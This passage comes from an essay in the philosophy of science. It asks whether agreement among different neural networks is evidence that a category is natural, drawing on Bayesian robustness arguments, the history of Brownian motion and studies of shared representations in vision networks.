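### Agreement that is too good to be true

A shared cause can produce agreement more reliably than the truth does, and further agreement then lowers confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70 per cent of British pots and 30 per cent of Italian ones. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made.

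The first few positive tests make a British origin more likely, and its probability peaks at about 95 per cent after five in a row. After twenty in a row it is only about 62 per cent. A normal British pot would almost certainly have failed at least one test by then, so a run that long is better evidence of added clay than of British clay.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to eyewitnesses at a police line-up. Witnesses pick out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. If the line-up is biased, they pick out the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in the Talmud, under which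 a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to condemn him.

A critical blog post, also titled *Too good to be true*, accepted most of the paper's conclusions as reasonable but suspected that the line-up result depends heavily on assuming independence. The suspicion is justified, because the model has witnesses at a fair line-up succeed or fail independently, which makes ten successes in a row extremely improbable. If all ten had seen the culprit close up in good light, their unanimity would be much less surprising, and a biased line-up would not be needed to explain it.

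The effect is easy to reproduce with learners. If the shared cause leads each learner to a category with probability 0.98 instead of 0.9, and the other figures stay the same, the likelihood ratio peaks at 3.9 with two learners and then declines, dropping just below 1 with nineteen. Agreement among all nineteen would then be very slight evidence against the category's being natural, because we would expect about two of them to miss a natural category. Perfect agreement among imperfect learners should therefore prompt a search for something that would make the task too easy.

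### Clues that conflict only in combination

Two results can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when neither is flawed. Stegenga and Menon give the example of a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood on the victim. If there are 100 suspects, the example works out as follows.

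| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, type A | 10 | 20 |
| Blond, another blood type | 20 | 0 |
| Not blond, type A | 20 | 0 |
| Not blond, another blood type | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

There are 30 blond suspects from La Jolla and 20 from elsewhere, so blond hair has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of La Jolla. The figures for type A blood are the same. Only 10 suspects from La Jolla have both features, against 20 from elsewhere, so the joint ratio is 0.5 and the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla is 0.33. Multiplying the two separate ratios would wrongly give a joint ratio of 2.25 and a probability of 0.69.

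The hair analysis and the blood analysis share no questionable assumptions, so they are ontically independent in Stegenga and Menon's terms. But hair colour and blood type are correlated among the suspects, and correlated differently in the two groups, so conditions 3 and 4 both fail. For La Jolla, for example, the probability of both features is 0.2, whereas the product of their separate probabilities is 0.36.

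Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common, but one can imagine an equivalent with learners. Suppose that most natural categories show up in either images or sounds but seldom in both, whereas categories that people have imposed by labelling show up in both or in neither. With the numbers in the table, a category found by an image network would probably be natural, and so would one found by a sound network, but one found by both would probably be a product of the labels. This can happen even when the sensors are very different, because the evidential value of agreement depends on how often each combination of results occurs among natural categories and among the rest.

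### Repeating a test and varying it

An investigator should usually prefer a new kind of learner to a repetition. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, though the thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* compares two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two instruments. An instrument is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the truth. In the paper, the instruments test a consequence of the hypothesis, but the arithmetic is simpler if they test the hypothesis directly.

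Let *r* and *a* both be 0.2. The probability of a positive report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is false, a ratio of 2.25. Positive reports from two independent instruments have a ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1. For two positive reports from the same instrument, the probabilities are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, a ratio of 7.25, so the repeated reports are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. An unreliable instrument would produce two positives in a row only 4 per cent of the time, so the repetition is a good reason to think that this instrument is reliable. Two reports from different instruments are weaker evidence that either one is reliable.

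Bovens and Hartmann prove that two instruments are better than one only if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) < 1/2.

An instrument always satisfies this condition if it has at least a 50% chance of being reliable. The exceptions come from instruments that are probably unreliable but would seldom give a positive report by chance.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating an unreliable instrument as a randomiser. A faulty instrument may instead be biased and make the same mistake every time, so a second report from it adds nothing. With the figures above, the ratio for the repeated evidence drops from 7.25 to 2.25, while the ratio for two instruments is still about 5.1, so the varied evidence now gives more support.

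Claveau's assumption suits a trained network much better. Running the same network twice on the same photographs normally gives the same numbers, and nobody would count the second run as new evidence. Training the network again from a different random start is an intermediate case, since the data and the objective stay the same.

The thesis has exceptions even with biased instruments. Claveau found that they return when sources can be partly independent, but in that model only if the sources are at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions among sources that are probably reliable, which arise when an investigator tests different consequences of a hypothesis instead of testing the same one twice.

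In one of their cases, the source is reliable with probability 0.75, and an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports with probability 0.33. Each consequence occurs with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 0.79. If the second report is instead about a different consequence, the probability falls to 0.67. The consequences are rare even when the hypothesis is true, so positive reports of two of them suggest that the source gives positive reports whatever the facts. The probability that it is biased in this way rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and to 0.67 after the report about a different consequence.

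An investigator of learners could face the same choice. They might expect a natural category to form a cluster and to help a learner predict properties it has never seen. If the same doubtful software tests for both and gives a positive result each time, the second positive result may be a reason to distrust the software. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". But when they compared fully shared sources with fully independent ones, the independent sources always gave stronger confirmation.

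In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider less extreme sources. A reliable source makes random errors, and a biased one leans towards positive reports but still responds somewhat to the truth. Repetition can be better here too. That depends only on whether a positive report from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from an unbiased source, not on how likely the source is to be biased.

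The shared cause in the earlier example leads learners to a category whether or not it is natural, so when that cause acts, their agreement has a ratio of 1. Without it, each learner has a ratio of 6. This result therefore favours using varied learners when bias makes the evidence less informative, as most bias presumably does. There are exceptions, but they give little reason to test a category only with ten similar networks when another that doesn't share their likely faults is available.

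### Working without the exact probabilities

The most serious practical objection is that nobody knows the numbers. We have no list of natural categories, so we can't check whether learners find 90 per cent of them. To know how often a shared cause misleads learners, we would already need to know a good deal about which categories are natural. Stegenga and Menon accept that their own four conditions face the same problem. To know that the conditions hold, experimenters would need to know how all their evidence fits together, including connections they may never have thought of. Schupbach also objects that condition 4 usually fails, because a false hypothesis typically leaves rival explanations that link the results.

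Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts measuring instruments with models. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all read 300 pounds and share no fault, your weight explains the agreement because it causes every reading. A mathematical model isn't causally connected to what it describes, so the truth of a conclusion doesn't by itself explain why several models with false assumptions all reach it. Learners fall somewhere in between because they are partly instruments and partly models.

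Investigators can obtain some of the numbers, for instance by measuring how often learners make the same mistakes. But they cannot obtain all of them, so a figure like 0.77 does not measure how likely a category is to be natural.

The calculation still shows how sure one would have to be that there is no shared cause. To get from a probability of 0.1 to 0.95, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 171. Agreement among learners exposed to a single shared cause can't provide this ratio unless the cause is present for fewer than 1 in 171 of the categories that aren't natural, or about 0.6 per cent. Few people who have looked at how image datasets are put together would be that confident. Anyone who claims near-certainty because many similar networks agree is implicitly assuming a figure this low.

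Estimating these probabilities can also help in choosing the next experiment, because the comparison between experiments often stays the same even when the estimates change a lot. If the shared cause is present for 5 per cent of the categories that aren't natural, agreement among five learners raises the probability that the category is natural to 0.69. If it is present for 50 per cent, the probability rises only to 0.18. People could reasonably disagree about which percentage is closer. In both cases, a sixth learner of the same kind adds almost nothing, while one unaffected by the shared cause multiplies the odds by six, raising 0.69 to 0.93 and 0.18 to 0.57. People who disagree about whether the category is natural may therefore still agree about which network to train next.

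## Choosing variations that rule out other explanations

The most useful learner to add is one that would probably disagree with the others if they were wrong. In 2018 Schupbach based an account of robustness analysis on this idea. A new method's agreement with earlier ones supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts that agreement and a rival explanation not yet ruled out predicts disagreement. Schupbach had experiments and mathematical models in mind, but an investigator can use the same rule to decide which learners to train.

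### From pollen to powdered stone

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed through a microscope that particles of *Clarkia pulchella* pollen were moving in water. He satisfied himself that neither currents nor evaporation explained the motion. This pollen is unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that only it moved this way. He then tried other plants, and their particles, which ranged from oblong to spherical, moved too, which ruled out the unusual form of *Clarkia* pollen as the explanation.

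The motion might still have come from a sexual drive in pollen, or from a vital force in all living matter. Other organic materials also moved, which counted against the sexual drive. Brown then ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and found the same motion in every mineral he could powder finely enough, which a vital force in living matter could not explain.

Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles. The motion persisted, though it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905 Einstein attributed it to the liquid's molecules, which move constantly and jostle the particles. Perrin compared the particles to a distant ship whose rocking reveals waves too far away to see. After reviewing the experiments, he concluded that movements within the liquid caused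 the motion, which ruled out the particles themselves and anything outside the liquid as its source.

In many of these experiments, Brown changed the powder and kept nearly everything else the same. Testing powdered stone mattered because, if a vital force caused the motion, the stone would have stayed still, whereas fifty more kinds of pollen would have moved either way. But ruling out rival explanations didn't supply the right one, which took almost 80 years to find.

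### The conditions for a useful step

Schupbach gives five conditions for a successful step in a robustness analysis:

- **Past detections:** Earlier methods have already given the result.
- **Success:** Both the target hypothesis and a rival explain those earlier results.
- **Competition:** Either the two hypotheses cannot both be true, or someone who accepts the rival no longer needs the target hypothesis to explain the earlier results.
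- **Discrimination:** In light of the earlier results, the target hypothesis would strongly explain agreement from the new method, and the rival would strongly explain its absence.
- **New detection:** The new method does give the result.

Molecular agitation and a vital force could both exist, so they compete only in the weaker sense.

To make "strongly explain" precise, Schupbach uses a measure of the explanatory power that a hypothesis *h* has over a result *e*:

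ε(*e*, *h*) = [P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)].

It ranges from −1, when *h* rules the result out, to 1, when *h* guarantees it. A value of 0 means that *h* is irrelevant to the result.

Suppose that after the pollen experiments someone considers only two explanations of the movement, molecular agitation and a vital force, and thinks them equally probable. Stone dust will move with probability 0.95 if the cause is molecular agitation and 0.05 if it is a vital force. The probability of molecular agitation will rise to 0.95 if the dust moves and fall to 0.05 if it doesn't. The explanatory power of molecular agitation over the dust's movement is (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. A vital force would explain a lack of movement equally well, so the experiment discriminates well between the two hypotheses. Another kind of pollen would be equally likely to move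 under both, so the explanatory power of either hypothesis over its movement would be 0.

Schupbach proves that a step meeting all five conditions raises the target's probability if the target and the rival exclude each other. If they are compatible, it typically does. The gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results. Suppose there is a 30 per cent probability that a category is natural, a 50 per cent probability that a quirk of the shared data explains the agreement, and a 20 per cent probability that something else does. If a new learner eliminates the quirk, and the other explanations make its result as probable as naturalness does, the probability that the category is natural rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. Eliminating a rival that had only a 5 per cent probability would raise it to 0.3/0.95, or about 32 per cent. Investigators should therefore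 usually test the most plausible surviving rival next, even if a less plausible one is easier to test. The other explanations include ones that nobody has thought of, and this procedure doesn't remove them.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects that the discrimination condition is too strong, at least for models, because it requires near-certainty that the new method will agree if the target hypothesis is true. Lehtinen argues that a modeller could be that confident only if the change already seemed irrelevant, in which case there would be little to learn. This seems to confuse the probability of agreement given the hypothesis with the overall probability of agreement. In the stone example, movement has a probability of 0.95 given molecular agitation but only 0.5 overall, so the experimenter can learn a lot from observing it.

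Learners sometimes miss real divisions, so even near-certainty is too much to expect of them. A weaker condition is enough for some support. The sixth learner in the previous section's example multiplied the odds by six, although it would have missed one natural category in ten.

### Diversity without independence

Schupbach thinks philosophers are wrong to define diversity as independence, because the experiments on Brownian motion were not independent in any of the usual senses. Seeing the motion in water makes it more likely that you will see it in ethanol. The experiments' possible errors were also connected, although Wimsatt's calculation requires them to be independent. If Brown's way of suspending pollen had misled him, he would have had reason to distrust his results with stone. The results are not independent even if the molecular hypothesis is false. If a vital force causes the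 motion, each kind of pollen that moves makes it more likely that the next kind will.

Requiring only partial independence doesn't solve the problem. Some of the experiments in Perrin's argument were far from independent, and Schupbach sees no reason to think the argument would have been better if they had been less closely connected.

Stegenga and Menon find the example of the vital force compelling but don't think it defeats their account. Independence if the hypothesis is false is only one of their four conditions, and they never claimed it was sufficient. They maintain that the four conditions together define one good kind of independent evidence. They also agree with Schupbach that this kind of independence doesn't provide all the support people expect from varied evidence.

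The two positions are largely compatible. Stegenga and Menon's conditions guarantee that evidence adds up when they hold, but they will seldom hold for learners, whose builders share so much. Schupbach's rule helps an investigator choose a method in those cases. It requires the investigator to name a rival explanation and work out what it predicts, which is usually easier than establishing that two networks have no relevant connection.

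### Rival explanations of agreement among learners

Suppose several image networks have all formed a category of dogs. The table lists six explanations for this agreement that don't require the category to be natural, and a variation that tests each one.

| Rival explanation | Variation | Prediction if the category is natural | Prediction if the rival is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common architecture:** the arrangement of computing units favours the category | Replace a convolutional network with a transformer and keep the data and objective | The transformer forms the category | The transformer groups the images differently |
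| **Common objective:** training rewards the networks for separating dogs from other things | Train a network to match two views of an image instead of naming what it shows | The category forms without the reward | The category disappears or merges with others |
| **Common data:** one collection has an accidental pattern, such as dogs nearly always on grass | Train on a separate collection that lacks the pattern | The new network groups dogs together whatever the background | The new network has no such group |
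| **Human selection of data:** people's habits of photographing and captioning create the category | Train on recordings that nobody framed or captioned, such as those from a camera on a timer | The category forms with roughly the same members | The category is missing or has different boundaries |
| **Common descent:** the networks began as copies of one trained network or learned from its outputs | Train a network from a random start on data that no other network produced | The unrelated network agrees with the rest | Only the related networks agree |
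| **Artefact of the similarity measure:** the formula gives almost any pair of networks a high score | Use a formula with different weaknesses, and also score unrelated representations | Both formulas score the networks well above unrelated representations | The new formula gives a low score, or unrelated representations score just as high |

Shared data and human selection need separate tests. A second collection of photographs from the internet may lack the first collection's accidental features, but people chose those photographs too. Similarly, moving from *Clarkia* pollen to other pollens ruled out the explanation based on the pollen's form but not the vital force. A camera on a timer is a better test of human selection, as powdered stone was of the vital force, but it is not a perfect one because someone still decided where to put the camera.

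A variation can help decide between explanations only if the new learner is capable of finding the category. A learner that receives only sound from a microphone can detect barking but can't distinguish a black cat from a white one. A network that is too small, or that has seen too few examples, may miss a category whether or not it is natural, so its failure is weak evidence for the rival explanation. To guard against this, an experimenter can first check that the learner finds undisputed categories of similar difficulty.

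Changing one thing at a time can also hide a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Lehtinen gives the example of Schelling's checkerboard model, in which neighbourhoods become segregated because residents mildly prefer neighbours of their own race. Racism in city planning could also produce segregation. If either cause is enough by itself, removing only one makes no difference to the result. Similarly, a shared architecture and shared data might each be enough to make learners form the same category. An experimenter who changed only the architecture, and then only the data, would find that the learners still agreed both times, and would wrongly dismiss both explanations. Testing a learner that differs in both respects avoids this mistake.

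Changing several things at once can make it hard to tell which change mattered. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses Ryan O'Loughlin's point that climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them doesn't isolate any single rival explanation. For learners, this is a problem mainly when they disagree. If a network with a new architecture and new data still forms the category, explanations based on the original architecture or the original data both lose support, but if it doesn't, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. A good set of learners would therefore include some that differ in only one respect, to locate the cause of any disagreement, and at least one that differs in as many respects as possible.

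### Whether agreement among models is evidence

Schupbach intends the account to cover mathematical models as well as experiments. One of the examples is the Volterra principle, which comes from a model of predators and prey:

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = −*γy* + *δxy*

Here *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate *α*, predators die at rate *γ*, and the terms in *xy* represent predation. The populations are in balance when *x* = *γ*/*δ* and *y* = *α*/*β*. If *α* = 1, *β* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.01, the balance is 50 prey and 10 predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1 lowers *α* to 0.9 and raises *γ* to 0.6. The balance shifts to 60 prey and 9 predators, so the poison increases the number of prey.

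The model assumes, unrealistically, that prey cannot hide. When modellers let the prey take cover, the principle still follows. On Schupbach's account, this rules out the rival explanation that the result came from the assumption about hiding.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement of this kind is not evidence about the world, because deriving a result again involves no new observation. Volterra, for example, used his model to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War. Data on those fish support Volterra's principle equally well whether one model implies it or ten. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that the models in Levins's method cannot be independent, because the method requires them to share an assumption. In 2025, writing with Brian McLoone, they argued that accounts of confirmation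 by robustness treat logical truths as evidence, even though a perfect reasoner would already know everything that follows from a set of assumptions.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied to the original charge by arguing that agreement among models instead supports the conditional claim that, other things being equal, a general poison will favour the prey if predators and prey depend on each other in this way. Finding out whether real species do so takes observation. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that this kind of reply misses Orzack and Sober's main criticism, which concerned the independence of the models.

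Lehtinen (2026) argues that agreement among models can support a claim about the world, but only indirectly. Climate models in which carbon dioxide rises reproduce past warming and predict future warming. If both results persist when modellers change other assumptions, such as those about clouds, we have reason to think that both depend on the carbon dioxide. Temperature records that support the account of past warming then also support the prediction, though the extra support may be small. Experiments don't need this indirect route, since their results are themselves observations. Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* argues instead that the same factors determine how much support agreement provides for both models and experiments.

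Harris's objection starts from the point that a fact about the world cannot by itself explain why models agree. If several epidemiological models all imply that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the explanation of their agreement must also include the claim that the models are adequate for this question, and not by luck. A model of a drug might predict the right concentration in the blood by luck, for example, while wrongly assuming that the liver breaks the drug down rather than the kidneys. Harris grants that instruments need a similar claim, since your weight explains a scale's reading only if the scale works.

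Harris goes further and argues that Schupbach's account can't apply when models make incompatible assumptions about the thing they represent. Harris imagines a detective who questions people in two rooms. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, so if two people name the same suspect, the explanation can't be that both saw it. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all have committed to giving the same answer, so no rival explanation predicts that the second person will disagree with the first. Room A represents modellers who think that at most one of their models can be adequate, and Room B represents modellers who think that the differences between their models are irrelevant. Modellers who don't know whether the differences matter are like a detective who doesn't know which room they are in. Harris concludes that the account fails for them too, because it fails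 in both rooms.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the rooms are equally likely, there is an even chance that the people in Room B saw the murder, and two people in Room A would agree half the time. Two people in Room B would always agree, so when the second answer matches the first, the probability that this is Room B rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that everyone in the room saw the murder rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The detective can compare a target hypothesis from one room with a rival from the other. Someone comparing a convolutional network with a transformer is usually in the same position, because they don't know in advance whether the difference matters to the category.

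Harris also suggests how agreement could count as evidence without any explanation of why it occurs. If exactly one person in Room A is a witness, the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. Applying this to models requires some idea of which models could be adequate and how well the available ones cover that range. The same would be true of learners, and adding learners that share a fault wouldn't improve the coverage.

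### Learners as instruments and as models

Harris's objection is about mathematical models, and it is much weaker against trained networks. Dogs affect the photographs, and the photographs affect the settings a network learns in training. If there were no gap between dogs and other animals, the photographs would be different, and the settings probably would be too. So a division in the world can be one cause of a network's category. The explanation still needs the claim that training preserves the division rather than creating it, but Harris already accepts that kind of claim for scales.

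The comparison with instruments has limits. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems in research as measurement instruments that learn how to get from data to the quantity of interest, unlike methods that use a fixed rule based on physics. The maker of a mercury thermometer knows why mercury rises and can predict when the readings will be wrong. Nobody can yet explain a large network or predict its errors in comparable detail, so investigators have to rely more on testing its reliability.

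A network, like a model, has assumptions built into its design. A convolutional network's small windows, for instance, amount to an assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. Such an assumption could produce a category much as a simplification in one of Levins's models could produce a result. But most of the numbers inside a network are unlike the terms of a model. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) quotes Boge's earlier description of a network's weights, biases and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content", whereas *γ* in the predator–prey model stands for the rate at which predators die. An investigator therefore can't test a network's assumptions by going through its parameters one at a time, and has to vary its architecture, objective or training procedure instead.

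Whether Orzack and Sober's charge applies depends on what the investigator varies. Two networks trained on the same photographs receive the same information about the world and differ only in what they compute from it. Someone with the photographs, both training programs and unlimited computing power could work out both sets of representations without observing any more dogs. Like a second model, the second network therefore adds no observations, but it can show whether the category depends on the first network's design.

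A network trained on new recordings adds observations, so its agreement with the first network is more like the agreement among Perrin's measurements. Changing the architecture or objective mainly tests whether a regularity belongs to the data or to the learner. To test whether the regularity extends beyond one collection, researchers need to change the data and sensors too.

Networks trained on separate observations can still agree for a reason other than the one being tested. Captions of animal photographs, for example, depend partly on the animals and partly on how people use words, and both influence a network that learns from the captions. Two networks trained on entirely separate collections of captioned photographs could therefore share a category because the people who wrote the captions spoke the same language.

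Experimenters can also test a cause by removing it. Lehtinen describes climate simulations that leave out the rise in carbon dioxide and typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. An equivalent test for learners would use artificial images of animals whose size, fur and ear shape vary continuously and independently, so that the animals don't fall into separate groups. If the learners still divided them into the same groups, their own assumptions would be the likely cause. If the groups disappeared, the original agreement probably came from the data, and the investigator could then ask whether the animals or the photographers were responsible.

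## Varying the architecture and the training objective

The architecture and the objective are the easiest parts of a learner to vary, because changing them requires no new data. In a controlled comparison, an experimenter changes one and keeps the other and the data fixed. If the learner still forms a given category, the original version of the changed factor was not necessary for it.

But training large networks is expensive, so most researchers download and compare networks that other people have trained. This gives them dozens or hundreds of learners, but the people who built those networks weren't trying to vary one factor at a time.

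### Factors that vary together

*MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compares 12 networks that analyse images of tissue samples. It estimates the effect of the objective as the average similarity between networks with the same objective minus the average similarity between networks with different objectives. It estimates the effect of architecture in the same way, and the larger difference should indicate the factor more closely associated with similarity. But only one of the 12 networks learned from labels, and it is also the only purely convolutional one. Anything that sets it apart from the other 11 therefore affects both estimates, and no analysis of these 12 networks can determine which factor is responsible.

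Larger collections have the same problem. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision networks. Thirty were supervised, which means they learned to name what an image shows. Twenty were self-supervised and learned from images alone, for instance by matching two views of one image. The other 14 had image–text training, in which they learned to match images with captions.

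Two networks might represent pictures of raccoons similarly but pictures of sunflowers differently. Ciernik and colleagues measured the similarity of all 2,016 pairs of networks on each of 23 image datasets, and checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between the pairs' similarity scores on two datasets averaged 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised networks and lowest when supervised networks were paired with image–text networks, while architecture made little difference.

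These correlations measure how stable the pattern of agreement is, not how much the networks agree. If every pair agreed much less on the second dataset but the pairs kept their relative positions, the correlation would still be high. The self-supervised networks had the most stable pattern, but the image–text networks resembled one another most.

Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that training objective and training data are linked in their collection of networks. All the networks trained on the largest datasets, which contain billions of captioned images, were image–text networks. None of the image–text networks were trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories, depending on the version. Comparing image–text networks with supervised ones therefore also compares captioned web images with ImageNet, so the apparent effect of the objective may partly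 come from the data.

On ImageNet, they found that many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations. Whatever its cause, this finding bears on naturalness because it shows that classifying these photographs accurately does not force every network into the same representation. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or cars, accurate networks did tend to have similar representations.

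### Different networks, same photographs

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, avoided the overlap by using only networks that learned from the same images. They took 35 networks trained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet and grouped them into families by architecture and objective. They then compared how the networks arrange images relative to one another, and found that networks in the same family were more alike than networks in different families. The gap between the average similarity within families and the average between families was nearly four times the typical spread of the scores. Architecture and objective therefore both affect what a network learns, even when the training images are the same.

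The families were harder to tell apart when Wu and colleagues used a more flexible measure, which recombines one network's numbers in whatever way best predicts another's. Networks from different families may therefore contain much the same information but weight it differently.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) divided the information in each network's representations into dimensions, which are weighted combinations of the network's numbers that vary independently across images. Using 872 photographs, they then tried to predict each dimension from the numbers in every other network. A dimension's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. It is about 0 for a dimension found in only one network and close to 1 for a dimension found in all of them.

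Chen and Bonner did this for three sets of trained networks. The first contained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values. The second contained 19 different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The third contained nine networks that shared one architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles made from images.

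In all three sets, most dimensions scored near 0, but a few scored near 1. Neither a common architecture nor a common task can fully explain those high scores.

Some of the universal dimensions correspond to recognisable categories. In the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions of a late layer grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Chen and Bonner also found that photographs with similar captions tended to lie close together on these dimensions (a correlation of 0.37), but not on the 100 least universal ones (0.00).

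Universality depends on which networks are compared, though. Chen and Bonner point out that among networks trained to count the red pixels in an image, the count would be universal but still useless.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues used many more networks and tested several possible causes of universality in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026). They showed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 networks, reduced each network's arrangement of the photographs to 50 dimensions, and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network typically gave about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions recurred imperfectly across networks.

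The shared dimensions mostly distinguished kinds of object. Differences between kinds accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions, but only about 29 per cent in the least universal tenth. The rest was variation between photographs of the same kind.

Mahner and colleagues then averaged the scores for each network and made five comparisons, each varying one factor and holding the others roughly constant. The probabilities in the table are corrected for the number of comparisons.

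| What varied | Networks | What stayed the same | Difference in universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers | Images and objective | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
| Visual task | 23 | Architecture and images | Large (p < 0.001), with object and scene recognition highest |
| Type of self-supervised training | 10 | Architecture and images | Higher for networks that learn by contrasting images, but not significant (p = 0.065) |
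| Use of captions in training | 9 | Type of architecture and images | Lower for networks trained only to match images with captions, but not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | Architecture, by matching | None detected (p > 0.99) |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. That is reasonable for architecture, although the uncertainty allows an effect of up to 29 per cent of the variance. It is much less convincing for the objective. When they varied the task and held the architecture and images fixed, the task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance between networks. The other two comparisons of objectives involved only ten and nine networks, so they could have missed a large effect. Without the correction, the comparison of self-supervised methods would have had a p-value of about 0.013, which most researchers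 would call significant.

The networks in the task comparison also had little in common with the rest of the collection. Their average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the kind of task, whereas the median for all 162 networks was 0.22. Networks trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. A network can presumably clean up a photograph of a dog without distinguishing dogs from cats, so its failure to form those categories is weak evidence against them. But it does suggest that learning from photographs produces the shared dimensions only when the training objective makes them useful.

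The shared dimensions also don't dominate the representations. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn to measure how much of a network's arrangement of images it accounted for, and this was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was. Networks can therefore share a category of animals and still arrange images very differently overall, which would explain how Wu and colleagues could distinguish the families.

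### Agreement with the brain

Another common way to compare networks is by how well they predict brain activity. Researchers scan people's brains while they look at photographs, fit a formula that predicts the activity in each part of the visual cortex from a network's activations, and test the formula on other photographs. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* compared 72 networks across 16 brain regions and found that even stark differences in architecture had very little effect on the accuracy of the predictions.

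In 2024 Conwell and colleagues published a larger benchmark with 224 networks. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well when other factors were held constant, and networks trained with captions did about as well as networks trained on images alone. The choice of training images made more difference. Mahner and colleagues, who took most of their networks from this benchmark, summarise the wider research as showing that the training objective, as well as the training data, often matters more than architecture.

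Networks with similar scores can still differ from one another. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* points out that the score may reflect the architecture, the task or the fitting to brain data, and that researchers need to separate these effects. The fitting can hide differences between networks because it uses only the parts of each network that help predict the brain data.

The dimensions that networks share with each other also tend to be the ones they share with brains. Chen and Bonner found that a dimension's universality correlated with how well human brain activity predicts it, at 0.65 in the set of networks with different architectures and 0.68 in the set with different tasks. Reducing each network to its ten most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the visual cortex. Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more universal dimensions better predicted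 both the activity of neurons in macaques and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. They suggest that the universal dimensions may reflect the visual world, since it shaped both brains and networks.

A brain is also a learner, and its architecture is very different from a transformer's, so its agreement with artificial networks is useful evidence that a category does not come from some peculiarity of those networks. But agreement with a human brain is almost no evidence that the category does not come from people. If people had put a category into the data that nature does not contain, we would still expect to find it in both their brains and the networks.

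Macaques provide somewhat better evidence, because they had no part in assembling ImageNet. But their visual system is closely related to ours, and the macaques in this experiment saw photographs that people had chosen.

### The untrained control

Networks show some agreement even before training. A network with random weights usually gives nearly identical outputs for nearly identical inputs, so two such networks may preserve many of the same similarities between inputs. An experimenter can measure this effect with an untrained control, which repeats the comparison on networks with random weights.

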